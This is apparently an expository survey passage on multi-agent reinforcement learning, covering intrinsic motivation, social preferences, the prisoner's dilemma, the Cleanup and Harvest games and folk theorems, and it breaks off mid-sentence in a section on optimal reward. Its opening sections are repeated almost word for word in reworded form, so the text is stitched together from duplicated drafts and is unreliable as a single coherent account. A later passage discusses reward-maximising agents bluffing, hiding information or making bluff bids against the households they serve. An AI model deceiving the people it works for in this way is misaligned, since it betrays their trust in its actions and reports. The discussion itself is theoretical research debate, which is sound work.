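# Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic reward in multi-agent learning: when designers must build in social preferences

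## Rewards, intrinsic motivation and social dilemmas

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent usually receives its own reward, a number that measures how well it is doing at its task. When the agents' interests partly conflict, training each one on its own reward sometimes produces cooperation and sometimes leads the group to ruin a resource they all depend on. Since the late 2010s, researchers have responded by adding other motives to the rewards, such as a dislike of unequal results or concern for others' success. They call these additions social preferences, a term from behavioural economics. It is unclear how necessary these additions are, because some groups of learners cooperate without them.

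### Learning from reward, alone and in a group

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in discrete time steps. At each step it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a reward and passes into a new state. Nobody tells it which action is right. It has to find a good policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, define the agent's goal as the highest expected return:

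E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value when γ is 0.99, but only about 0.003 per cent when γ is 0.9. The choice of γ matters a great deal when the harm from a selfish act arrives late.

Most experiments on social preferences use "actor-critic" algorithms. The agent's actor holds the policy, and its critic predicts the return. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the algorithm makes that action more likely in future. Two common examples are A3C and PPO.

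The standard description of several agents learning together is the Markov game. All agents act at the same moment, their joint action determines the next state, and each agent has a reward function of its own:

rᵢ = Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N),  s′ ~ P(· | s, a₁, …, a_N),  for i = 1, …, N

Agent i's reward and the probability of each possible next state s′ depend on the current state s and the actions of all N agents. In many of these games, each agent sees only its surroundings. The reward rᵢ that comes from the game itself is the agent's *extrinsic reward*.

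The simplest way to train agents in such a game is to give each one an ordinary single-agent algorithm. Each agent is then an *independent learner*, which learns from its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Single-agent algorithms generally assume that the environment follows fixed rules, but here it keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. An agent's best policy therefore changes whenever another agent's policy changes, which Wong and colleagues call the moving-target problem.

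If the agents' strategies stop changing, they are likely to have reached an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. A game may also have several equilibria, some much better than others, and the one the group reaches then depends on how learning proceeds.

### Two uses of "intrinsic motivation"

In psychology, intrinsic motivation is what moves a person to do something for its own sake. Researchers who study single agents borrowed the term for drives that resemble curiosity. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis trace the approach to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of the early 1990s. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent when its predictions improve. The agent gets no reward for merely being correct, so it has no reason to stay with what it already knows.

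Barto and colleagues also tested what such rewards are good for. Their agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid with two boxes that could contain food. They measured success by how much food the agent ate, and searched 54,000 reward functions for the one under which it ate the most. In one version of the experiment, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best reward function gave a high reward for eating. It also penalized hunger slightly less when a box was half open (−0.01) than at other times (−0.05). An agent with this reward function played with the boxes while they were empty, so it already knew how to reach and open them when the food came. Rewarding the agent for opening boxes therefore helped it eat more, even though opening them did not itself count as success.

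In work on several agents the term has a different sense. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, write the reward from which agent i learns as a sum:

rᵢ = rᵢ^ex + rᵢ^in

An agent's reward can have two parts, the first of which is its extrinsic reward. The name "intrinsic motivation" is sometimes kept for a second part that depends on other agents' extrinsic rewards, but a slightly wider definition is more convenient because some designs use other information. Here, an *intrinsic motivation* is any term added to an agent's extrinsic reward that makes the agent value something else as well. A *social preference* is an intrinsic motivation that depends on how other agents are doing, a definition that follows *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026). Altruism is a social preference, and so is the dislike of unequal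 rewards given to the agents in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018).

Designers add both curiosity and social preferences to an agent's reward as a means to some other end. But curiosity mostly helps the agent find rewards it is already trained to seek, while a social preference can lead it to pass up extrinsic reward it has learned how to get.

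Barto and colleagues argue that extrinsic and intrinsic rewards differ in degree, depending on how directly the rewarded behaviour bears on evolutionary success. They reject the view that extrinsic rewards come from outside the agent and intrinsic ones from inside, because they hold that every reward signal arises inside the agent. Even the reward from food, they note, depends on hunger as well as on the food. They add that learning algorithms work the same way whatever generates the signal.

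For agents that people design, extrinsic and intrinsic reward terms are best distinguished by who wrote them and why. Extrinsic terms belong to the task, and the designer uses them to score the result. The designer adds intrinsic terms to change what the agents learn. Suppose one agent loses 50 points because another agent fined it under the rules of the game, and a second agent loses 50 points because its designer made it averse to being ahead. The learning algorithm treats the two losses identically, but only the fine counts toward the *collective return*, which is the sum or average of all the agents' extrinsic rewards.

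### From the prisoner's dilemma to larger groups

In a social dilemma, each agent can gain by acting selfishly, but all do better if all cooperate. To *cooperate* here is to act for the group at a personal cost, and to *defect* is to take the selfish gain. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* illustrates it with two prisoners who must each choose between staying silent (cooperating) and confessing (defecting). The payoffs below, with the row player's first, are the default values in *Play Contexts and Generic Prisoner’s Dilemma*, part of the documentation for Axelrod, a library for simulating such games.

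| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 point for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. They then get 2 points in total, instead of the 6 they would get if both cooperated.

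The table shows two motives for defecting. *Greed* is the gain from exploiting a partner who cooperates (5 instead of 3), and *fear* is the loss from cooperating with a partner who defects (0 instead of 1). Chicken has greed without fear, and in each of its pure-strategy equilibria one player cooperates and the other defects. The Stag Hunt has fear without greed, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria. Once two learners in a Stag Hunt are both cooperating, therefore, neither can gain by defecting, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each always can.

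A table of this kind becomes unwieldy with more than two players and leaves out most of what makes real dilemmas hard. Du and colleagues point out that real cooperation extends over time and comes in degrees, and that an agent must learn a whole course of behaviour to carry out a decision to cooperate. Researchers therefore study *sequential social dilemmas*, Markov games in which they can classify policies as cooperative or defecting.

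To show the incentives in a larger group they use a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. Take one agent and suppose that ℓ of the others cooperate while the rest defect. The diagram plots two curves against ℓ:

- R_c(ℓ + 1), the average payoff to a cooperator if this agent cooperates too;
- R_d(ℓ), the average payoff to a defector if it defects.

The prisoner's dilemma gives the smallest possible diagram. The cooperation curve rises from 0 at ℓ = 0 to 3 at ℓ = 1, and the defection curve rises from 1 to 5.

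Hughes and colleagues count a game as a sequential social dilemma if it meets three conditions. Everyone must do better when all cooperate than when all defect. A cooperator must get a higher reward among other cooperators than among defectors who exploit it. At least one of the two motives, fear or greed, must also be present. There is fear if the defection curve lies above the cooperation curve at the left of the diagram, where few others cooperate, and greed if it lies above at the right, where most do. The diagram also shows which way the group will drift, because cooperators have a reason to switch wherever defection brings a higher reward. Their number falls there and rises wherever cooperation brings the higher reward.

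### Cleanup and Harvest

Much of the evidence on social preferences comes from two games, Cleanup and Harvest (called Clean Up and Commons Harvest in some later versions). Hughes and colleagues described the rules of both in 2018 for groups of five agents on a two-dimensional grid. Each agent can move, turn and fire a beam, and sees a 15 × 15 window around itself. Eating an apple earns 1 point.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, and they grow more slowly the more waste there is in a river some distance away. At each step, new waste appears with probability 0.5 until it covers 40 per cent of the river, at which point apples stop growing. Agents have a second beam that removes waste, but using it earns no reward, and they cannot eat apples while they are at the river. Each episode starts with too much waste for apples to grow, so a group in which nobody cleans gets none.

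Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a faster reimplementation of these and other games, express the growth rule as a formula. If f is the polluted fraction of the river, the probability that an apple grows is

P = α · min( max( (f − θ_d) / (θ_r − θ_d), 0 ), 1 )

where α is the highest possible rate, θ_d is the pollution level at which growth stops and θ_r is the level at which it reaches its maximum. If growth stops at 40 per cent and peaks in a clean river, then a river that is 20 per cent polluted yields apples at half the top rate.

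In Harvest, which has no river, an eaten apple can grow back only if other apples remain within two horizontal or vertical moves. The chance of regrowth rises with the number of those apples. A bare patch stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. SocialJax has lower regrowth rates than the 2018 game. The waiting times in the table are calculated from the regrowth probabilities, assuming the neighbouring apples remain.

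| Apples nearby | Chance per step, Hughes and colleagues | Average wait | Chance per step, SocialJax | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps | 0.025 | 40 steps |

In the newer version, a square with a single neighbouring apple takes on average as long to recover as a whole episode of the older game. This makes overeating much harder to repair, so returns from the two versions are not directly comparable. Later versions also change the map and sometimes the number of players, often to seven.

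Cleanup is a *public goods* dilemma, in which an agent must do unrewarded work to provide something everyone shares. Harvest is a *commons* dilemma, in which an agent must resist a personal benefit that depletes something everyone shares. In both games, defecting brings an immediate reward, while the damage comes later and is spread over the whole group. This makes it hard to work out which earlier action, or which agent, caused a reward, a problem known as *credit assignment*. For example, an agent that strips a patch at step 200 may find nothing to harvest at step 600, and nothing in its reward connects the two events.

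Both games also let agents punish one another with a fining beam. When the beam hits, the agent that fired it loses 1 point and the target loses 50. There is no penalty for a miss. Each hit therefore lowers the group's total by 51 points, as much as 51 apples add, so a group can collect many apples and still have a poor collective return. In some versions of the games, the beam only sends the target away or takes it out of play for a while.

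To check that the games are dilemmas, researchers have to build cooperators and defectors and measure what they earn. Hughes and colleagues built theirs by altering the environment. In Harvest they prevented some agents from gathering apples where few were left, and in Cleanup they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small group reward. Guo and colleagues used agents trained on a common reward as cooperators and agents trained on individual reward as defectors.

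The SocialJax diagrams show greed in Cleanup, where apples grow only if at least three agents cooperate, but an agent does better by staying in the field when enough others are cleaning. They show fear in the open-map version of Harvest. A single defector is enough to do severe damage by eating the last apples in a patch, but an agent does better by holding back if all its partners do. On this evidence, Harvest looks more like a Stag Hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, though I would not rely too heavily on the comparison.

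## Rewards, intrinsic motivation and social dilemmas

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several artificial agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent usually receives its own reward, a number that measures how well it is doing at its task. When the agents' interests partly conflict, training each one on its own reward sometimes leads them to cooperate and sometimes leads them to ruin a resource they all depend on. Since the late 2010s, researchers have responded by adding other motives to the rewards, such as a dislike of unequal results or a concern for the success of others. They call these additions social preferences, a term from behavioural economics. It is an open question how far they are necessary, because some groups of agents cooperate without them.

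### Learning from reward, alone and in a group

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in discrete time steps. At each step it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a reward and passes into a new state. Nobody tells it which action is right. It has to find a good policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, define the agent's goal as the highest expected return:

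E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value when γ is 0.99, but only about 0.003 per cent when γ is 0.9. The choice of γ matters a great deal when the harm from a selfish act arrives late.

Many experiments on social preferences use actor-critic algorithms. One part of the agent, the actor, holds the policy, and another, the critic, predicts the return. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the algorithm makes that action more likely in future. A3C and PPO are two common examples.

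The standard description of several agents learning together is the Markov game. All agents act at the same moment, their joint action determines the odds of each possible next state, and each agent has a reward function of its own:

rᵢ = Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N),  for i = 1, …, N

Agent i's reward rᵢ depends on the state s and on what all N agents do. Because this reward comes from the game itself, it is called the agent's *extrinsic reward*. In many of these games, an agent sees only the part of the world around it.

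The simplest way to train agents in such a game is to give each one an ordinary single-agent algorithm. Each agent is then an *independent learner*, which learns from its own reward and treats the others as part of its environment. Most single-agent algorithms assume that the environment follows fixed rules, but here it keeps changing because the other agents are learning too, so the best policy for one agent changes whenever another agent's policy does. Wong and colleagues call this the moving-target problem.

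If the agents stop changing their strategies, the natural stopping point is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. A game may also have several equilibria, some much better than others, and which one the group reaches then depends on how learning unfolds.

### Two uses of "intrinsic motivation"

In psychology, intrinsic motivation is what moves a person to do something for its own sake. Researchers studying single agents borrowed the term for drives that resemble curiosity. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis trace the approach to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in the early 1990s, which proposed rewarding an agent for improving its predictions. Correct predictions alone earn no reward, so the agent has no reason to keep exploring what it already knows.

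Barto and colleagues also tested what such rewards are good for. Their agent moved around a 6 × 6 grid with two boxes that could contain food. They measured success by how much food the agent ate, and searched 54,000 reward functions for the one that led it to eat the most. In one version of the experiment, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best reward function gave a high reward for eating, but it also penalised hunger slightly less when a box was half open (−0.01) than at other times (−0.05). An agent with this reward played with the boxes while they were empty, so it had already learned to reach and open them when the food came. Rewarding the agent for opening boxes therefore helped it eat more, even though opening them did not itself count as success.

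In work on several agents the term has a different sense. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, write the reward from which agent i learns as a sum:

rᵢ = rᵢ^ex + rᵢ^in

An agent's reward can have two parts, the first of which is its extrinsic reward. Some researchers call the second part "intrinsic motivation" only when it comes from other agents' extrinsic rewards. A wider definition is more convenient here because some designs use other information. An *intrinsic motivation* is any term added to an agent's extrinsic reward that makes the agent value something else as well. A *social preference* is an intrinsic motivation that depends on how other agents are doing, a definition that follows *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026). Altruism is a social preference, and so is the dislike of unequal rewards that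 Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave their agents in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*.

In both uses, the added term is a means to another end. But curiosity mostly helps an agent find rewards it would have pursued anyway, while a social preference can lead it to pass up extrinsic reward it knows how to get.

Barto and colleagues argue that extrinsic and intrinsic rewards can't be distinguished by whether they come from outside or inside the agent, because every reward signal arises inside it. Even the reward from food, they note, depends on hunger as well as on the food. They add that learning algorithms work the same way whatever generates the signal. They conclude that the difference is one of degree and depends on how directly the rewarded behaviour bears on evolutionary success.

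For agents that people design, it is useful to distinguish reward terms by who wrote them and why. Extrinsic terms belong to the task and make up the score by which the designer judges the result. Intrinsic terms are ones the designer adds to change what the agents learn. Suppose one agent loses 50 points because another agent fined it under the rules of the game, and a second loses 50 points because its designer made it averse to being ahead. The learning algorithm treats the two losses identically, but the *collective return*, which is the sum or average of all the agents' extrinsic rewards, includes only the fine.

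### From the prisoner's dilemma to larger groups

In a social dilemma, each agent can gain by acting selfishly, but all do better if all cooperate. *Cooperating* means acting for the group at a personal cost, and *defecting* means taking the selfish gain. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates it with two players who must each choose between remaining silent (cooperating) and confessing (defecting). The payoffs below are the default values in *Play Contexts and Generic Prisoner's Dilemma*, part of the documentation for the Axelrod library, which simulates such games. The row player's payoff comes first.

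| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player earns 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player earns 1 point by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. They then earn 2 points in total, when they could have earned 6 by both cooperating.

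The payoffs in this table create two separate motives to defect. *Greed* is the gain from exploiting a partner who cooperates (5 against 3). *Fear* is the loss from cooperating with a partner who defects (0 against 1). Some dilemmas contain only one of them. Chicken has greed without fear, and in each equilibrium where neither player randomizes, one cooperates and the other defects. The Stag Hunt has fear without greed, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria. Two learners who reach mutual cooperation in a Stag Hunt therefore have no reason to leave it, whereas each player in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma always has a reason to defect.

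A table of this kind becomes unwieldy with more than two players and leaves out most of what makes real dilemmas hard. Du and colleagues point out that real cooperation extends over time and comes in degrees, and that an agent that decides to cooperate must still learn a whole course of behaviour to do so. Researchers therefore study *sequential social dilemmas*, Markov games in which they can label some policies as cooperative and others as defecting.

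To show the incentives in a larger group they use a Schelling diagram, which takes its name from the economist Thomas Schelling. Take one agent and suppose that ℓ of the others cooperate while the rest defect. The diagram plots two curves against ℓ:

- R_c(ℓ + 1), the average payoff to a cooperator if this agent cooperates too;
- R_d(ℓ), the average payoff to a defector if it defects.

The prisoner's dilemma has the smallest possible diagram. At ℓ = 0, the cooperation curve is at 0 and the defection curve is at 1. At ℓ = 1, they are at 3 and 5, respectively.

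Hughes and colleagues call a game a sequential social dilemma if it meets three conditions. Everyone does better when all cooperate than when all defect, a cooperator gets more reward among cooperators than among defectors, and there is at least one of two motives to defect, fear or greed. Fear is present if the defection curve lies above the cooperation curve at the left of the diagram, where few others cooperate, and greed if it does so at the right, where most do. The diagram also shows how the number of cooperators will change. It falls wherever defection brings more reward, because cooperators have a reason to switch, and rises wherever cooperation does.

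### Cleanup and Harvest

Much of the evidence on social preferences comes from two games, Cleanup and Harvest (Clean Up and Commons Harvest in some later versions). In Hughes and colleagues' 2018 experiments, five agents play on a two-dimensional grid. Each agent can move, turn and fire a beam, and it sees only the part of the grid around it. Eating an apple earns 1 point.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, and they grow more slowly as waste builds up in a river some distance away. At each step new waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until it covers 40 per cent of the river and apples stop growing. Agents carry a second beam that removes waste, but using it earns no reward, and an agent at the river cannot eat apples in the field. Each episode starts with enough waste to stop apple growth, so a group in which nobody cleans gets no apples.

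Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a faster reimplementation of these and other games, express the growth rule as a formula. If f is the polluted fraction of the river, the probability that an apple grows is

P = α · min( max( (f − θ_d) / (θ_r − θ_d), 0 ), 1 )

where α is the highest possible rate, θ_d is the pollution level at which growth stops and θ_r is the level at which it reaches its maximum. If growth stops at 40 per cent and peaks in a clean river, then a river that is 20 per cent polluted yields apples at half the top rate.

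In Harvest, which has no river, an eaten apple can grow back only if other apples remain within a radius of two squares, and the chance rises with their number. A bare patch stays bare until the 1,000-step episode ends. SocialJax has lower regrowth rates than the 2018 game. The waiting times in the table follow from the regrowth probabilities, assuming the neighbouring apples remain.

| Apples nearby | Chance per step, Hughes and colleagues | Average wait | Chance per step, SocialJax | Average wait |
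|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps | 0.025 | 40 steps |

Overeating is much harder to recover from in the newer version, so returns from the two versions are not directly comparable. Later versions also change the map and sometimes the number of players, often to seven.

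Cleanup is a *public goods* dilemma, in which an agent must give up some personal benefit to do work that provides something everyone shares. Harvest is a *commons* dilemma, in which each agent can benefit by depleting a shared resource, so cooperating means holding back. In both games, defecting brings an immediate reward, while the harm comes later and is spread across the group. This makes it hard to work out which earlier action, or which agent, caused a reward, a problem called *credit assignment*. An agent that strips a patch at step 200 may find nothing to eat at step 600, and no signal in its reward connects the two events.

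Both games also let agents punish one another with a fining beam. A hit takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target, and a miss takes none. Each hit therefore takes 51 points from the group's total, the reward for 51 apples, so a group can eat many apples and still have a poor collective return. Some other versions have no fine, and a hit only sends the target back to a starting point or removes it from play for a while.

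To check that the games are social dilemmas, researchers have to build cooperators and defectors and measure what they earn. Hughes and colleagues built theirs by altering the environment. In Harvest they prevented some agents from gathering apples where few were left, and in Cleanup they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small group reward. Guo and colleagues used agents trained on a common reward, in which everyone receives the same group signal, as cooperators and agents trained on individual reward as defectors.

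In the SocialJax diagrams, Cleanup shows greed. Apples grow only if at least three agents cooperate, and when enough others are cleaning, an agent does better by staying in the field. The open-map version of Harvest shows fear. A single defector can do severe damage by eating the last apples in a patch, but an agent whose partners all hold back does better by holding back too. On this evidence, Harvest looks more like a Stag Hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. This result depends on the policies being compared, though, and a more careful defector that took a few extra apples without ever emptying a patch might still earn more than it would by holding back.

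### Collapse, priors and the designer's choice

A group *collapses* when its members use up a shared resource or fail to provide a shared good, and so earn little or nothing. This can also happen to language-model agents, not only to small neural networks trained from scratch. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put teams of language-model agents into versions of the two games with hidden rules. In the Harvest version, every team ate everything in the orchard before time ran out.

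A group can avoid collapse and earn a high collective return while two of its members do all the cleaning and eat almost nothing. Hughes and colleagues therefore also report equality, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient (a common measure of inequality), and sustainability, which is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. In Harvest, low sustainability means that the agents ate early and then had little left.

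A *prior* is anything the designer builds in before learning starts, such as a term in the reward, a feature of the learning algorithm, a choice of training partners or a rule of the game. Even a plain independent learner has priors. For example, its discount factor determines whether an apple that regrows in 200 steps is worth waiting for.

Du and colleagues describe a common aim in this research as the search for a "minimal set of maximally general priors". One reason for this aim is that researchers who want to explain how cooperation arises among self-interested agents learn little from agents built to cooperate. Adding motives also has practical drawbacks, since the designer has to choose the strength of each one, and a motive that works in one game may have little effect in another or leave the agent open to exploitation.

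Hughes and colleagues object to the obvious shortcut of rewarding every agent for the group's total. They argue that this makes credit assignment worse as the group grows, because each agent receives rewards it did nothing to bring about. They add that the total may not be available, for example where rewards are private, and that agents trained this way overfit to their training partners. A common reward is also a prior like the others, and a strong one.

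Designers then need to know when it is enough to specify each agent's own reward and when they must add something more. Mohamed and colleagues take it as established that independent learners fail to cooperate in Cleanup and Harvest. This could be either because the games have no cooperative equilibrium for selfish agents, or because one exists but ordinary learning fails to reach it.

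## When an agent's own reward can be enough in theory

### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that an agent needs only its own reward to become intelligent, socially as well as in other ways. It explains each ability that makes up intelligence by how it helps the agent obtain more reward. A squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger must still recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the place, because otherwise it goes hungry. Under this hypothesis, a designer does not have to set separate goals for perception, memory or language, because one simple reward will produce them all if the environment is rich enough.

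Silver and colleagues consider social intelligence from the point of view of a single agent whose environment contains other agents. Researchers often define it instead as finding an equilibrium of a game. An agent that can anticipate and influence others usually earns more reward, so Silver and colleagues conclude that reward maximisation will produce social intelligence wherever the environment requires it. They expect such an agent to bluff or hide information in some settings, and to randomise its actions so that others cannot exploit it. It may also earn more than it would at an equilibrium by taking advantage of other agents' mistakes. They add that a single agent maximising its reward has one optimal value, whereas a game may have several equilibria with different values.

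These claims are about one agent's abilities, so the hypothesis could be true even if every group of reward maximisers collapsed. An agent that bluffs or hides information often gains at someone else's expense. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that correctly predicts its partner's cooperation earns most by defecting. In Cleanup, an agent that can tell when enough others are at the river knows when it can stay in the field. The point about a single optimal value does not carry over to groups either. An agent has a definite best policy only once the others' behaviour is fixed, and when all of them are learning, the game may again have several possible outcomes.

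Silver and colleagues do not guarantee that learning will be fast or succeed in every environment. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat called their hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that its proponents repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. This criticism is partly fair for social dilemmas, since the hypothesis is compatible with both cooperation and collapse.

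*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) argues against using a single number as the reward and prefers a vector, which lists a separate reward for each objective. Combining the objectives into a weighted sum fixes the trade-off between them in advance, and no single number can express some priorities, such as a rule that any gain in safety outweighs every gain in speed. The paper regards social intelligence as a natural case of several objectives. A competitor has to weigh its immediate goal against the effect of its actions on its opponents' later choices, and partners with different needs have to find a trade-off they all accept.

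This argument does not settle whether agents need social preferences. An agent that maximises its long-run return already weighs immediate gains against its opponents' later reactions, provided it can learn what those reactions are, and most designs with social preferences also add everything up into one number. The reply's example of software agents that trade locally generated electricity for households is more relevant. Vamplew and colleagues point out that bluff bids might maximise an agent's reward and still be unacceptable to the people it serves. They also suggest that an agent could in principle develop an internal reward for fairness, much as people evolved a sense of it, but they think it more practical for designers to build in several objectives from the start.

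### How selfish players can sustain cooperation

Selfish agents can have a reason to cooperate if they meet repeatedly. Each agent can then base its choice on what happened before, so an agent that defects now may lose the other's cooperation later. Game theorists call the main results on this subject folk theorems.

Take the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose both players use a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until someone defects and defecting for ever after. A player that keeps cooperating has a discounted return of

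3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3 / (1 − γ)

A player that defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ / (1 − γ)

Cooperating is at least as good if 3 / (1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ / (1 − γ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, or

γ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

When γ is 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. When γ is 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and defection about 5.7. *Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter that uses the same payoffs, treats the discount factor as the probability of another round, which makes the expected number of rounds 1 / (1 − γ). On that reading, selfish players can sustain cooperation even when the game lasts only two rounds on average.

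The threat is credible because a player who expects the other to defect forever can do no better than to defect too. Game theorists call an equilibrium *subgame perfect* if the strategies remain best replies after every history of play, including those in which someone has broken the arrangement.

Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham state a more general result, for any finite number of players, in *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*. If some combination of actions gives every player strictly more than an equilibrium of the single-round game does, and all the players are patient enough, then the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which they choose that combination in every round. Their proof uses the same grim threat. In this sense an agent's own reward can be enough, because a selfish agent cannot gain by abandoning cooperation.

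The result depends on several conditions, one of which is that the players don't know which round is last. If they know, both defect in that round because they have no future cooperation to lose. Their choices in the round before then can't affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes prove this for any finitely repeated game whose single round has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium. The argument does not apply to a Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in a single round.

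The players must also be able to detect a defection and remember it. This is easy with two players and two actions, but an agent in Harvest sees only part of the grid and may never find out who emptied a patch. In a larger group, punishing by defecting also harms the agents who cooperated. If four agents stop cleaning the river because the fifth never helped, they all go without apples.

In games with many small time steps, an agent with a γ close to 1 can still be impatient on the timescale of the dilemma. Suppose γ is 0.99 per step and an agent needs 100 steps to notice a defection and respond. The discount factor from one "round" to the next is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which is too low for the grim threat to work with these payoffs.

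### Why learners may miss a cooperative equilibrium

Lecture notes from the University of Georgia show that, for the same payoffs, always defecting remains an equilibrium of the repeated game because a player who cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1. Game Theory 101's *The Folk Theorem* notes that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many equilibria. The theorem establishes that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but it does not describe how players would find it.

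Independent learners act more or less at random early in training, so no partner is yet punishing defection. Against a partner that cooperates half the time whatever the other agent does, cooperating earns 1.5 points per round on average and defecting earns 3. Each agent therefore learns from its early experience to defect, and if both learn this quickly, neither ever meets a partner that rewards cooperation.

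*Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) measured how often this happens in a slightly milder game, where the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is 4 instead of 5. The agents remembered only the previous round. The paper checked all 16 deterministic strategies this memory allows and found three that form a subgame-perfect equilibrium when both players use them: always defecting, grim trigger and Pavlov. Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise. After a single defection, two Pavlov players both defect once and then return to cooperation.

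They then paired two agents that used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. The agents played 40,000 rounds in each of 1,000 runs. Over the last 5,000 rounds, the median payoff was 2.78 per round, close to the 3 points for mutual cooperation, but the 25th percentile was only 1.51. With the same game and algorithm each time, selfish agents learned to cooperate in many runs and did poorly in many others.

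This record is better than one might expect from *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, in which Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) write that simple reinforcement learners typically end up with outcomes worse for everyone in even the simplest social dilemmas. The details of the game matter a great deal. Babes and colleagues note that if exploiting a cooperator earns 5 points, players need to remember two rounds to have a comparable equilibrium. A defector gains 2 points at once and loses only 2 points later from one round of mutual defection, which is never enough to deter it when γ is below 1. If the punishment lasts two rounds, cooperation holds when γ + γ² ≥ 1, or when γ is at least about 0.62.

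Exploration also disrupts cooperation. The learners in this experiment chose a random action in 10 per cent of rounds, and half of those choices would be defections. Two grim-trigger players who made mistakes at this rate would cooperate for only about ten rounds on average before one of them triggered permanent punishment. Learners can therefore sustain only equilibria that tolerate mistakes, a condition that is not part of the folk theorem. Some later algorithms reach cooperative equilibria more reliably by accounting for how their partners learn.

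### Why a different reward can serve the designer better

An agent can do badly even without partners when its reward copies exactly what the designer wants. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the designer's measure of success, which they call fitness, from the reward that the agent learns from. Their *optimal reward* is the reward function that leads a particular agent to the highest expected fitness:

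r* = arg max E[ F(h) ], over all reward functions r in a set R

Here F is the fitness function, and h is the history that results when an agent with reward r learns over its lifetime in an environment drawn at random from some collection. The set R includes a reward that copies F, so the best reward in R does at least as well as the copy, and whether it does better depends on the agent.

The gap can be very large. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated a bird looking for worms on a 3 × 3 grid with three corridors. A worm was hidden at the end of one corridor, and whenever the bird ate it, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird could see a worm only when they were on the same square. It learned a model of its world and used it to plan, but the model was built on the false assumption that the bird's current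 observation contained everything relevant. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

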